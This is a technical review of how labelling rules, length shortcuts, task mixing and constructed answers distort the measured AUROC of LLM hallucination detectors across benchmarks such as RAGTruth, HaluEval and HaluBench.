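A labelling rule that rejects correct long answers can raise the score of a detector that flags long answers. Suppose a model writes 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.50. If the rule marks every long answer wrong but labels the short ones correctly, 25 answers are marked right, all short, and 75 are marked wrong, 50 of them long. AUROC compares each answer marked wrong with each answer marked right. In two thirds of these pairs, the "wrong" answer is long and the "right" one short, so the detector ranks them correctly. The remaining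 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC rises to 0.83.

Suppose another detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on the true labels and ignores length. A third of the answers now marked wrong are really correct, and the detector doesn't separate them from the other correct answers. Its AUROC therefore falls to 0.70, which is 0.13 below the length detector's, even though the length detector doesn't detect any errors.

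Random mistakes do less harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show what happens if a rule flips each label with probability $p$, whatever the answer:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}\,(1-2p) + p$$

The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With $p = 0.1$, detectors with true scores of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured scores of 0.74 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks but their order stays the same.

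### The same answers under two rules

Janiak and colleagues calculated every AUROC twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from their GPT-4o-mini judge. The table shows averages over their three datasets for prompts without worked examples. Effective rank, their own indicator, measures how spread out the hidden states are. Answer length is the length of the answer under test.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
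|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length beats every detector on both models under ROUGE, but semantic entropy comes first on both under the judge. Among the six detectors, effective rank came first on Llama under ROUGE but fourth under the judge, so a team that used only ROUGE could have published it as an improvement. Janiak and colleagues present effective rank as a negative result and a warning about how ROUGE can mislead the development of new methods.

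The results of the two rules differ most for Mistral, which tended to write longer answers than the prompt asked for. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8 per cent under ROUGE and 39.0 per cent under the judge, so ROUGE rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. Semantic entropy ranked fourth of six detectors on that dataset under ROUGE and first under the judge.

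Eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset scored higher under the judge. On Llama's trivia answers, perplexity and semantic entropy each gained about 0.06.

The paper's abstract says that detectors lose up to 45.9 per cent of their performance. That figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The drop of 0.268 is 31 per cent of the original score, but Janiak and colleagues divide it by the new, lower score to get 45.9 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper they divide by the original score, so effective rank's average fall on Llama appears as 20.2 per cent in one table and 16.7 per cent in another. Neither method is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

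A more serious doubt about this example is that perplexity's score of 0.852 may come from using it in reverse. Janiak and colleagues also report that Mistral's perplexity falls as its answers get longer (correlation −0.42). If ROUGE marks long answers wrong, the "wrong" answers should mostly have low perplexity, and perplexity should score below 0.5. None of the 108 scores for this type of prompt is below 0.5, although many are barely above it, so the calculation probably reverses any detector that scores below 0.5. The 0.852 would then belong to a detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of error, the opposite of how people use it. The example would still show that anything related to length scores well under ROUGE, but not that perplexity as people normally use it scored well and then failed.

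Perplexity's average on Mistral under ROUGE is uncertain too. It includes a score of 0.516 on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, but a later table gives 0.842 for what seems to be the same detector.

### What people said about the disputed answers

Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. They chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. It must also include answers on which the two agreed, although an appendix describes it as consisting of disagreements. Each rule caught 95.7 per cent of the real errors. If they had disagreed about every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each error, and the two shares would add up to 100 per cent.

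The published figures are consistent with a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 correct ones. Each rule marked 67 of the 70 wrong answers as wrong, but ROUGE also marked 100 of the correct answers as wrong, while the judge marked 24. Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge.

Both rules would do better on a random sample, because disputed answers are over-represented in this one. The judge is clearly the better of the two, but 24 of its 27 mistakes go in the same direction, and such a pattern can favour a detector. The judge's prompt may have contributed to these mistakes. As printed in the paper, it opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, apparently left over from the prompt for the answering model.

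ROUGE was at least as good a choice as other automatic measures. Janiak and colleagues compared five automatic measures with the judge's labels, including BERTScore, which compares texts by their numerical representations. ROUGE had the highest AUROC on both models, 0.88 and 0.83. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the cut-off used to convert ROUGE scores to right or wrong, since the raw scores contain a good deal of information.

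### How much of the length signal is real

Length still scores 0.64 on both models with the judge's labels, so it contains some information about errors. Janiak and colleagues varied how much detail the prompt asked for. The median wrong answer was almost three times as long as the median correct one when the prompt asked for concise answers, but the medians were nearly identical when it asked for detailed ones. Accuracy also fell from 69.7 to 60.4 per cent with the detailed prompt. So a length detector that works with one prompt may be useless with another.

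Janiak and colleagues' claim that length heuristics can match or exceed detectors such as semantic entropy holds only in isolated cases under the judge's labels. The best length heuristic, which averaged the length of ten samples generated with worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.713 on Mistral, against 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. On Llama it scored below both.

The more closely a detector follows length, the more it can gain from ROUGE labels. EigenScore looks particularly dependent on them, because its correlation with length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. EigenScore did lose far more measured performance than semantic entropy when the judge replaced ROUGE.

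### Seven rules and eight detectors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether this problem extends beyond one pair of rules. They scored eight detectors on four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters, changing only the labelling rule. The seven rules included versions of ROUGE, measures based on text representations, and two kinds of model-based judge.

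The ranking of detectors changed with the rule. Detectors based only on answer length were competitive under the word-overlap and representation-based rules, but came last under the judges. Perplexity, supervised probes and sequence probability also moved a great deal. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it falls with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens gets 0.73 and one of twelve gets 0.28. The longer answer is therefore rated as more doubtful by this detector, and its length also lowers its ROUGE score.

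To decide which rules to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people assess each of 450 answers. The two judges, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check consistency between texts, agreed best with people. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came third. It requires the whole reference to appear in the answer and ignores everything else, so it would accept the *Pride and Prejudice* answer, but also an answer that lists several candidates, one of them correct. These three rules gave more stable rankings than the others.

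The original evaluations of several detectors used the marking rules that did badly here. Santilli and colleagues list *INSIDE*, which introduced EigenScore, as using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, an answer containing a one-word reference is marked correct only if it has at most three words. Part of EigenScore's reported advantage may therefore have come from answer length, although the size of the effect depends on how short the original answers were. Simple baselines may have benefited too. Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias inflated the rank of sequence probability in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

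Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a team could gain by choosing its rule for marking answers wrong after seeing the results. In their reference ranking, which averages over several judges, perplexity was among the top three detectors in 12.5 per cent of cases. With the most favourable rule for each case, that rose to 44.4 per cent. Answer length, used as a detector, rose from 31.2 to 56.2 per cent, and only one of the 14 methods gained nothing. These are deliberate worst cases, but a team with honest intentions could get a similar benefit by trying a few thresholds and keeping the one that seemed to work.

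### Rules that fail on some kinds of text

A rule that works on one dataset can fail on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six families of hallucination measures: word overlap, similarity of representations, a trained consistency evaluator, a method that generates and answers questions, a classifier trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 as a judge. It compared five of these measures and a combination of them with human labels on five sets of dialogues and question-answer pairs.

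GPT-4 had the best average F1, 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing, and never dropped below 0.66. The dialogue classifier scored 0.83 on one of the dialogue sets and 0.49 on another. Some measures labeled every response a hallucination. In two sets where most responses were hallucinations, they therefore agreed with the better measures most of the time.

Kulkarni and colleagues then applied the measures to the output of 37 answering models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Only GPT-4's judgments consistently showed fewer hallucinations in larger models. Versions of Google's Gemma model that often declined to answer did badly on one similarity measure but well by GPT-4's judgments. The choice of rule can therefore change which answering model seems more truthful, as well as which detector seems more accurate.

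#### TruthfulQA

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, argue that one labelling rule can make every detector look useless. They tested four detectors (a token-probability baseline, word overlap between samples, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT) on compressed versions of two 3-billion-parameter models. For 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, they labelled answers by matching their words to the dataset's multiple-choice options. All eight AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.59. On TriviaQA, with a different rule, the same detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.89.

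Mittal and Mittal blame the rule because it put the models' accuracy at 59.5 and 62.0 per cent, while published figures for open models of this size are below 30 per cent. They conclude that it accepted about half of the wrong answers. This check is quick and sensible, and the labels do look unreliable. However, wrongly accepted answers alone do not explain why the detectors scored so low. If 30 per cent of all answers were correct and the rule also accepted a random set of wrong answers making up another 30 per cent, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still score 0.65. Either the rule also rejected many correct answers, or the detectors really did worse on TruthfulQA. The second is plausible, since three of the four measure disagreement between samples and so tend to miss misconceptions.

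The TriviaQA results used as the healthy comparison fail the same accuracy check. The exact-match rule marked only 12 of 200 answers correct for the Llama model and 5 for the Qwen model. Janiak and colleagues' judge marked 71 per cent of a larger Llama model's TriviaQA answers correct. A smaller, compressed model should do worse, but 6 per cent is hard to believe. The rule probably rejected correct answers written as full sentences, so the high AUROCs may partly measure how well each detector recognises very short answers. Relabelling the same answers would settle both questions, but Mittal and Mittal leave that to later work.

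Judge models also have trouble labeling answers to TruthfulQA questions. Janiak and colleagues compared labels from GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 and found a kappa between 0.85 and 0.94 on their three main datasets but only 0.71 on TruthfulQA, so they dropped that dataset.

### When detectors mark words instead of answers

Some detectors highlight the words they classify as false. Scoring them requires a rule for how well a highlighted span must match the one a human annotator marked. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and the metric used with it.

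In the false sentence "Pride and Prejudice was published in 1812", an annotator might mark "published in 1812". One detector might highlight "1812" and another the whole sentence.

| Metric | Highlights "1812" | Highlights the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of spans | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Character F1 is based on shared characters, so the second detector wins. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, counts a highlight as correct if it lies completely inside the annotated span, so the first detector wins. The first detector seems more useful to a reader here, but Span Coverage F1 is easy to exploit, because highlighting a single character inside each annotated span gives a perfect score while covering about 3 per cent of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it with a measure of overlap.

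Human annotators disagree about span boundaries often enough to affect scores. In 154 English examples, each marked by several annotators, 22 per cent of the pairs of differing annotations had one nested inside the other. Belikova and Rykov also scored each annotator against the rest. For the same annotations, changing the reference from text marked by most of the other annotators to text marked by any of them lowered the exact-match score from 0.29 to 0.07 and raised Span Coverage F1 from 0.41 to 0.75.

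### How reliable judge models are

Janiak and colleagues and Santilli and colleagues both recommend replacing ROUGE with judge models. The evidence for doing so is strong for short factual answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares a judge with a human annotator on 50 answers from each model for each type of question. They agreed on 98.0 per cent of answers to questions with a single correct answer, 99.3 per cent for questions with several answers, and 100 per cent for ambiguous questions. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), a manual check of 100 outputs found one disagreement with the judge, on a longer, paraphrased answer.

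Mislabelling even 2 per cent of answers can matter if the errors correlate with a detector's scores. For example, a detector might have an AUROC of 0.80 on 1,000 answers, half of them wrong. If the judge marks 20 correct answers as wrong, and these are the 20 answers the detector found most suspicious, the measured AUROC rises to 0.84. This is an extreme case, and random errors would lower the AUROC slightly instead. But an increase of 0.04 is larger than many gaps between competing detectors.

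LLM judges are less reliable when the reference answer contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 judge models to grade against the new references. On science questions with a random replacement, grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 92.7 to 35.1 per cent for Qwen-2.5-72B, which Santilli and colleagues used as a judge. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given.

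Real datasets rarely contain references as absurd as some of these replacements, and plausible false references caused smaller drops. The problem also mostly affects older models. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, although Lee, Hwang and colleagues write that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. On the science questions, a version of Qwen-3 that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. The results still matter for the re-runs in the previous section, because several of them used GPT-4o-mini, and a judge like that may ignore an outdated or wrong reference and grade from memory.

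A similar problem affects answers based on documents, where a statement can be true but missing from the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, added true or false descriptions of people and places to correct summaries. LLM judges then sorted the summaries into correct, true but unsupported, and false. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for guessing. Judges had the most trouble with true but unsupported statements, because they tended to rely on information from their training rather than the source. Sorting into three classes is harder than the yes-or-no decision in most detector tests, but the result is still a reason for caution about judge labels on summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. It also makes it more plausible that differences in labelling caused the conflicting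 RAGTruth scores in the previous section, where only one of the two teams used a judge.

### Whether a judge can favour some detectors

A judge that grades partly from memory could inflate the scores of detectors that draw on similar knowledge. Suppose the answering model makes a common mistake that the judge would also accept. The judge marks the answer correct, and a detector in which the answering model grades itself does not flag it, so the detector gets credit for missing an error. Santilli and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, even when the same model answers and judges, because judges make few mistakes, but they did not measure it.

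Using a judge from another company may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

Using several judges reduces the influence of one model's quirks or one prompt's wording, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate a separate AUROC with each judge's labels and average the results. They found that when they used a single judge, the choice of judge could give a detector's average score a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halved it.

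Another option is to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have checked, and correct for them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied such corrections for comparisons between models. When the same estimated error rates are used for two models but the judge's true error rates differ between them, the corrected comparison can favor the wrong model and still look very certain. Detector comparisons carry a similar risk, because overall error rates don't show whether the judge's mistakes fall on the answers that a particular detector flags as suspicious. To check for this, researchers need human labels on a random sample of the test answers. They can then compare each detector's scores on the answers the judge mislabeled with its scores on the rest.

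## Test sets that let a detector score well without detecting errors

Even when every label is correct, a detector can score well without detecting errors if some other feature of the test set predicts which answers are wrong. Researchers call this a shortcut. Answer length became a shortcut under ROUGE because of how ROUGE assigns labels. Other shortcuts come from how test sets are assembled, for example by mixing tasks with very different error rates or by taking right and wrong answers from different authors.

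### Task mix in RAGTruth

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six LLMs answer everyday questions from web passages, summarise news articles, and describe restaurants and bars from structured records of their facilities and reviews (data-to-text writing). Human annotators checked all 17,790 responses and marked any unsupported passages. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its data-to-text responses, 52 per cent of its answers and 46 per cent of its summaries.

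In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how this imbalance affects ReDeEP, a detector with some of the best published results on RAGTruth. ReDeEP gives a high score when certain parts of the model attend little to the supplied text and other layers add a lot from what the model learned in training. On LLaMA-2 7B, the token-level version had an AUROC of 0.73 when the three tasks were pooled, but only 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries when each task was evaluated separately.

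They then built a rule that ignores the response and outputs 1 if the task is data-to-text and 0 otherwise. Its pooled AUROC is 0.71.

#### How pooling produces the score

Suppose each task supplies 100 responses, with the hallucination rates given above. That makes 184 wrong responses, 86 of them data-to-text, and 116 right ones, 14 of them data-to-text. They form 21,344 pairs of one wrong and one right response:

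| Wrong response | Right response | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| data-to-text | other task | 86 × 102 = 8,772 | 1 |
| other task | data-to-text | 98 × 14 = 1,372 | 0 |
| both data-to-text, or neither | | 11,200 | ½ |

The rule's AUROC is therefore (8,772 + 5,600) / 21,344, or 0.67. For any yes-or-no rule, the same result follows from the share of wrong responses it flags (TPR) and the share of right ones it flags (FPR):

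$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.467 - 0.121}{2} = 0.67$$

The published figure is higher because the rates of 86, 52 and 46 per cent describe the whole corpus, while the test used only 150 responses per task. The hallucination rates in the test portion were 82, 35 and 34 per cent. These come from classifiers in Dubanowska and colleagues' tables that flagged every response, so their precision equals the hallucination rate. With the test rates, the rule flags 123 of 226 wrong responses and 27 of 224 right ones, giving an AUROC of 0.7119, the same as the published value.

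The same counts imply that about 94 per cent of ReDeEP's lead over guessing comes from comparing responses to different tasks. Only 27 per cent of the pairs compare two responses to the same task, and ReDeEP ranks about 55 per cent of those correctly. To reach its overall score of 0.73, it must rank about 80 per cent of the pairs from different tasks correctly. The rule ranks 79 per cent of those pairs correctly.

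Two other answering models show the same pattern. Dubanowska and colleagues report the rule's score only for LLaMA-2 7B, but their published rates, precision and recall are enough to calculate it for the others.

| Answering model | ReDeEP, data-to-text | ReDeEP, questions | ReDeEP, summaries | ReDeEP, pooled | Task rule, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
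| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

#### Real signal behind the shortcut

ReDeEP still scores between 0.60 and 0.65 on questions for all three models, so it seems to detect some errors there. Pooling can also hide a real improvement. A detector that ranked pairs from different tasks as ReDeEP does, but ranked 75 per cent of same-task pairs correctly, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.78 on LLaMA-2 7B. That is only 0.05 higher than ReDeEP's, although the detector would be far more useful on any one task. Recognising the task doesn't help users, because they already know which task they gave the model.

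Detectors that read hidden states can easily use this shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain records in JSON, a format with braces and field names. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear classifier that recognised these prompts from LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states without a mistake. This shows that the information is available to a probe, though a given probe may not rely on it. Separate scores for each task would show how much the shortcut matters.

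Task mix may also help explain why SAPLMA scored 0.46 on RAGTruth for Hussain and Kantarcioglu but between 0.70 and 0.78 in the OpenHalDet benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering. Of its 500 responses, 153 (31 per cent) are hallucinated, which is much closer to the 29 per cent rate for those two tasks than to the 43 per cent rate for the whole corpus. They therefore probably left out the data-to-text task, so a detector could not raise its score by recognising that task. If OpenHalDet kept all three tasks, SAPLMA's higher scores there could come partly from distinguishing between tasks.

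### Wrong answers written to order

Belikova and Rykov distinguish test sets by where the hallucinations come from. A model may make mistakes naturally or under conditions designed to cause them, or researchers may construct wrong answers. Constructing them is easy because the answers need no separate labeling, but it often means that the right and wrong answers come from different people or models.

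The best-known constructed set is *HaluEval*. For one part of it, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions with reference answers from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and had ChatGPT write a plausible wrong answer to each. One demonstration in the prompt changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". The prompt lets the wrong answer run about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote all the wrong answers in this part and none of the right ones, so a detector could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. HaluEval also has dialogues and summaries made in a similar way. Its 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels don't have this problem.

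#### The text-similarity control

To measure how far wording alone gives the labels away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a control that never looks inside a model:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The tf-idf step turns each text into a list of word weights in which rarer words count more. The cosine is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if the texts share no words. The control scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute a detector's result to the wording when the detector scores within 0.05 of the control.

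As printed, the formula can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the similarity it gives for a pair of answers is the same whichever one is being tested. The two highway answers share two of their three words, so with equal weights their similarity is 0.67 in both cases.

Perhaps the code instead compares the answer under test with the reference. The right answer then matches itself and scores 1, "U.S. Highway 70" scores 0.67, and the control separates almost any constructed pair. But a detector doesn't normally have the reference answer. This comparison would also give the medical pairs a score close to 1 instead of 0.71, so it remains unclear what the control measures.

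Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that detectors can see the correct answer, because HaluEval puts both answers in the prompt. But people normally run HaluEval with one answer per prompt. Li, Cheng and colleagues show the model a question with one of the two answers, chosen at random, and *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, also describes one answer per prompt. Li, Cheng and colleagues added the true answer only in a separate experiment, and ChatGPT's accuracy on the questions fell from 62.6 to 49.2 per cent. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's criticism therefore applies only when the prompt contains both answers, while the difference in authorship affects every use of the constructed pairs.

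A detector that scores about the same as the control may still use different information, because two methods can both reach 0.70 while ranking different answers as suspicious. To check, researchers could take answers that the control rates as equally similar to the reference and test whether the detector still separates right answers from wrong ones.

#### From 0.96 to 0.62

Stronger evidence comes from a test of DRIFT, the probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu propose. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62, still above guessing, when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. The detector stayed the same, so the supplied answers probably account for much of the original score. Other differences may also have contributed to the 0.34 drop, because the model's own answers required new labels and contained different mistakes, which may be harder to detect than planted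 ones.

Most of the methods gained nothing from HaluEval's shortcut. Of the 22 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested, 15 scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on it. Several well-known detectors, including semantic entropy and EigenScore, were also designed for answers that models generate themselves. The paper's wider conclusion is that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the field's reported progress. That conclusion therefore needs evidence that the original results came from affected test sets, which a weak score on HaluEval does not provide.

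#### What HaluBench contains

Only 900 of the 15,000 items in HaluBench, which Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lynx*, contain natural answers by LLMs, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the test set as freely generated. Those 900 items come from RAGTruth. About 10,000 others come from HaluEval's question-answering part, and another 4,000 come from four datasets on finance, medicine and reading comprehension. In half of those 4,000 items, GPT-4o made a small change to the reference answer so that it contradicted the source.

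HaluBench's answers did therefore come with the dataset, as suspected, and the best scores in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's "clean" results come mainly from constructed answers. The text control's score of 0.77 on HaluBench is consistent with this. Their diagram gives about 0.50 for freely generated data and includes HaluBench in that group. The results table doesn't support that figure for HaluBench or for RAGTruth, which has no score in the table.

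SAPLMA's score of 0.91 on HaluBench could partly come from differences in who wrote each answer, rather than from detecting errors. However, SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, which supplies two thirds of HaluBench. The prompt format probably has a large effect on the score, and running SAPLMA on HaluEval with one answer per prompt would test this.

#### The same detectors on constructed and natural answers

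Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) provide a more useful comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They tested several detectors on HaluEval, the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and TRIVIA+, a new set of natural answers with human labels. The table gives the AUROC of three of these detectors. The fine-tuned model is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral trained on labelled answers from the dataset it is tested on. SelfCheckGPT and the LLM judge both use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the judge sees the source text but no labels.

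| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth, questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| Judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that constructed hallucinations are easier to detect. They emphasise F1, which exaggerates the difference. Hallucinations are rarer on RAGTruth's questions, so marking every answer as a hallucination gives an F1 of 0.30 there and 0.67 on HaluEval. On AUROC, the judge does no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned model's almost perfect score on HaluEval could come from recognising ChatGPT's style, which only that detector could learn from labelled examples. But SelfCheckGPT, which learns from no labels, scores 0.32 higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, while the fine-tuned model scores 0.13 higher. A learned style therefore can't be the only reason for the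 higher scores. The fine-tuned model also reaches 0.87 on RAGTruth's natural answers, so it can do more than recognise ChatGPT's writing.

### Errors in the labels

A nearly perfect score can be suspicious if some labels are wrong. Ravi and colleagues had experts check 200 HaluBench items from the four smaller datasets, and the experts agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. If 6 per cent of labels were wrong at random in a balanced test, a perfect error detector would have an AUROC of 0.94. HaluEval's label error rate is unknown. But ChatGPT wrote two answers meant to be wrong for each question, and Li, Cheng and colleagues had it keep the more plausible one, which makes it more likely that some "wrong" answers are right. If enough are, the fine-tuned model's 0.999 is higher than a perfect error detector would score, so the model must be detecting which process produced an answer and not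 only whether it is true.

Natural answers are harder to label. Two annotators agreed on whether a RAGTruth response contained a hallucination in 91.8 per cent of cases, and a third person reviewed considerable disagreements. Some labels also follow debatable conventions. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't mention it. Treating a blank field as a "no" also counts, for example writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating when the record doesn't say. The second convention applies only to data-to-text writing, so it adds to the difference in hallucination rates between tasks. Niu and colleagues tagged both kinds of case, so other teams can recalculate scores without them.

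Niu and colleagues describe RAGTruth's test portion as a random selection of 150 items per task. A random selection should contain about 77 hallucinated answers by LLaMA-2 7B, give or take 6, but the test portion contains 52. The reason is unclear. The lower hallucination rate doesn't directly affect AUROC within a task, but it may cause a threshold chosen on the training data to flag too many test answers.

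#### When the detector supplies the labels

Wrong labels distort a detector's score most when the detector makes the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues scored their detectors on TRIVIA+ with human labels, then again with labels from an LLM judge that agreed with the human labels 75 per cent of the time. With the judge's labels, the F1 of one detector, a version of the same judge with three examples in its prompt, rose from 0.69 to 0.93. SelfCheckGPT rose from 0.68 to 0.76 and the fine-tuned model from 0.66 to 0.71. When they instead flipped 15 per cent of the human labels at random, the three-example judge's F1 fell to 0.61.

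Santilli and colleagues expected only limited favouritism when an LLM judge labels the test. This case is more extreme than most, because the same LLM, with almost the same prompt, apparently produced the labels and served as the winning detector. It still shows that a detector can appear to lead SelfCheckGPT by 0.17 when its lead under human labels is only 0.02.

### Overfitting to a few public test sets

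A team can also fit a detector to a test set by trying several layers, thresholds or prompts on it and reporting the best. Consider a detector that guesses on the 150 LLaMA-2 7B answers to RAGTruth's test questions, 52 of which are wrong. Its AUROC has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{52 + 98 + 1}{12 \times 52 \times 98}} = 0.05$$

If a team tested 32 independent detectors that guessed at random, one for each layer of the model, the best would score about 0.60 on average. Probes on neighbouring layers give similar results, so picking the best layer raises the score by less than this. But ReDeEP's scores within tasks are mostly between 0.50 and 0.65, so even a modest gain from selection would matter.

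Chen and colleagues used the test labels to choose thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model because the validation and test sets had different hallucination rates. They acknowledge that this can inflate F1. The judge has no threshold to tune, so its competitive F1 is more convincing. Settings can also greatly affect other detectors' scores. ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly, a small set of document-based answers, was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

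Careful teams can still overfit collectively, because they learn from earlier papers which ideas worked on the same test answers. *LUMINA* (2025) and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) both evaluate new detectors on RAGTruth, years after its release. Using several test sets helps less than it seems to when they share material. HaluBench includes parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth, so good scores on both HaluEval and HaluBench are closer to one independent result than to two. RAGTruth, Dolly and TRIVIA+ all use questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches.

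A detector can also learn to recognize how a benchmark's altered answers were made. Ravi and colleagues trained their detector, Lynx, partly on answers that GPT-4o had altered, and used the same method to make the altered answers in HaluBench. They report that Lynx outperforms GPT-4o on HaluBench, but part of that advantage may come from training on the same kind of alterations.

#### Benchmark text in training data

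LLMs may have been trained on the test material. RAGTruth draws on the public training sets of MS MARCO and the news collection CNN/Daily Mail, and HaluEval has been public since 2023. An answering model that has memorised the material may make fewer mistakes, and an LLM judge may have memorised the reference answers. When a test pairs a reference answer with an invented one, the reference answer may also be more familiar to the model. A detector based on probabilities could then separate the two without any evidence about which is true.

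There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results, average log-probability scored 0.49 on HaluEval, so familiar wording didn't separate the answers, although their prompt format makes this result hard to generalise. RAGTruth allows another indirect check because it includes both older CNN/Daily Mail articles and recent news. The models hallucinated in 30.9 per cent of summaries of the older articles and 27.6 per cent of summaries of the recent ones. If memorisation helped, we would expect the older articles to have the lower rate, but they were almost twice as long, which could have cancelled out any benefit. We can also infer little from these results about newer models, whose training data may contain the benchmarks themselves.

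### Seven requirements for a benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

1. hallucinations that LLMs produced naturally
2. test labels that people have checked
3. tasks with long source documents
4. training labels with realistic errors
5. both contradictions of the source and additions it doesn't support
6. answers from several LLMs
7. several subject areas

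They regard natural hallucinations and human-checked labels as essential. None of the 23 existing sets they examined met all seven requirements. HaluEval, whose answers are constructed, fails both essential requirements. ERBench relies on automatic labels, and HADES contains text in which researchers replaced selected words. RAGTruth has natural answers and human labels but no deliberately imperfect training labels.

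That last shortcoming doesn't make RAGTruth a worse test. Imperfect training labels are useful for studying how supervised detectors cope with them, but they don't affect whether a test score reflects errors. Only TRIVIA+ fully meets this requirement, so the finding that every earlier set falls short is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The list also has no requirement that would catch the problem with RAGTruth's task mix. To catch it, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing detectors with naive rules based on features of the training set.

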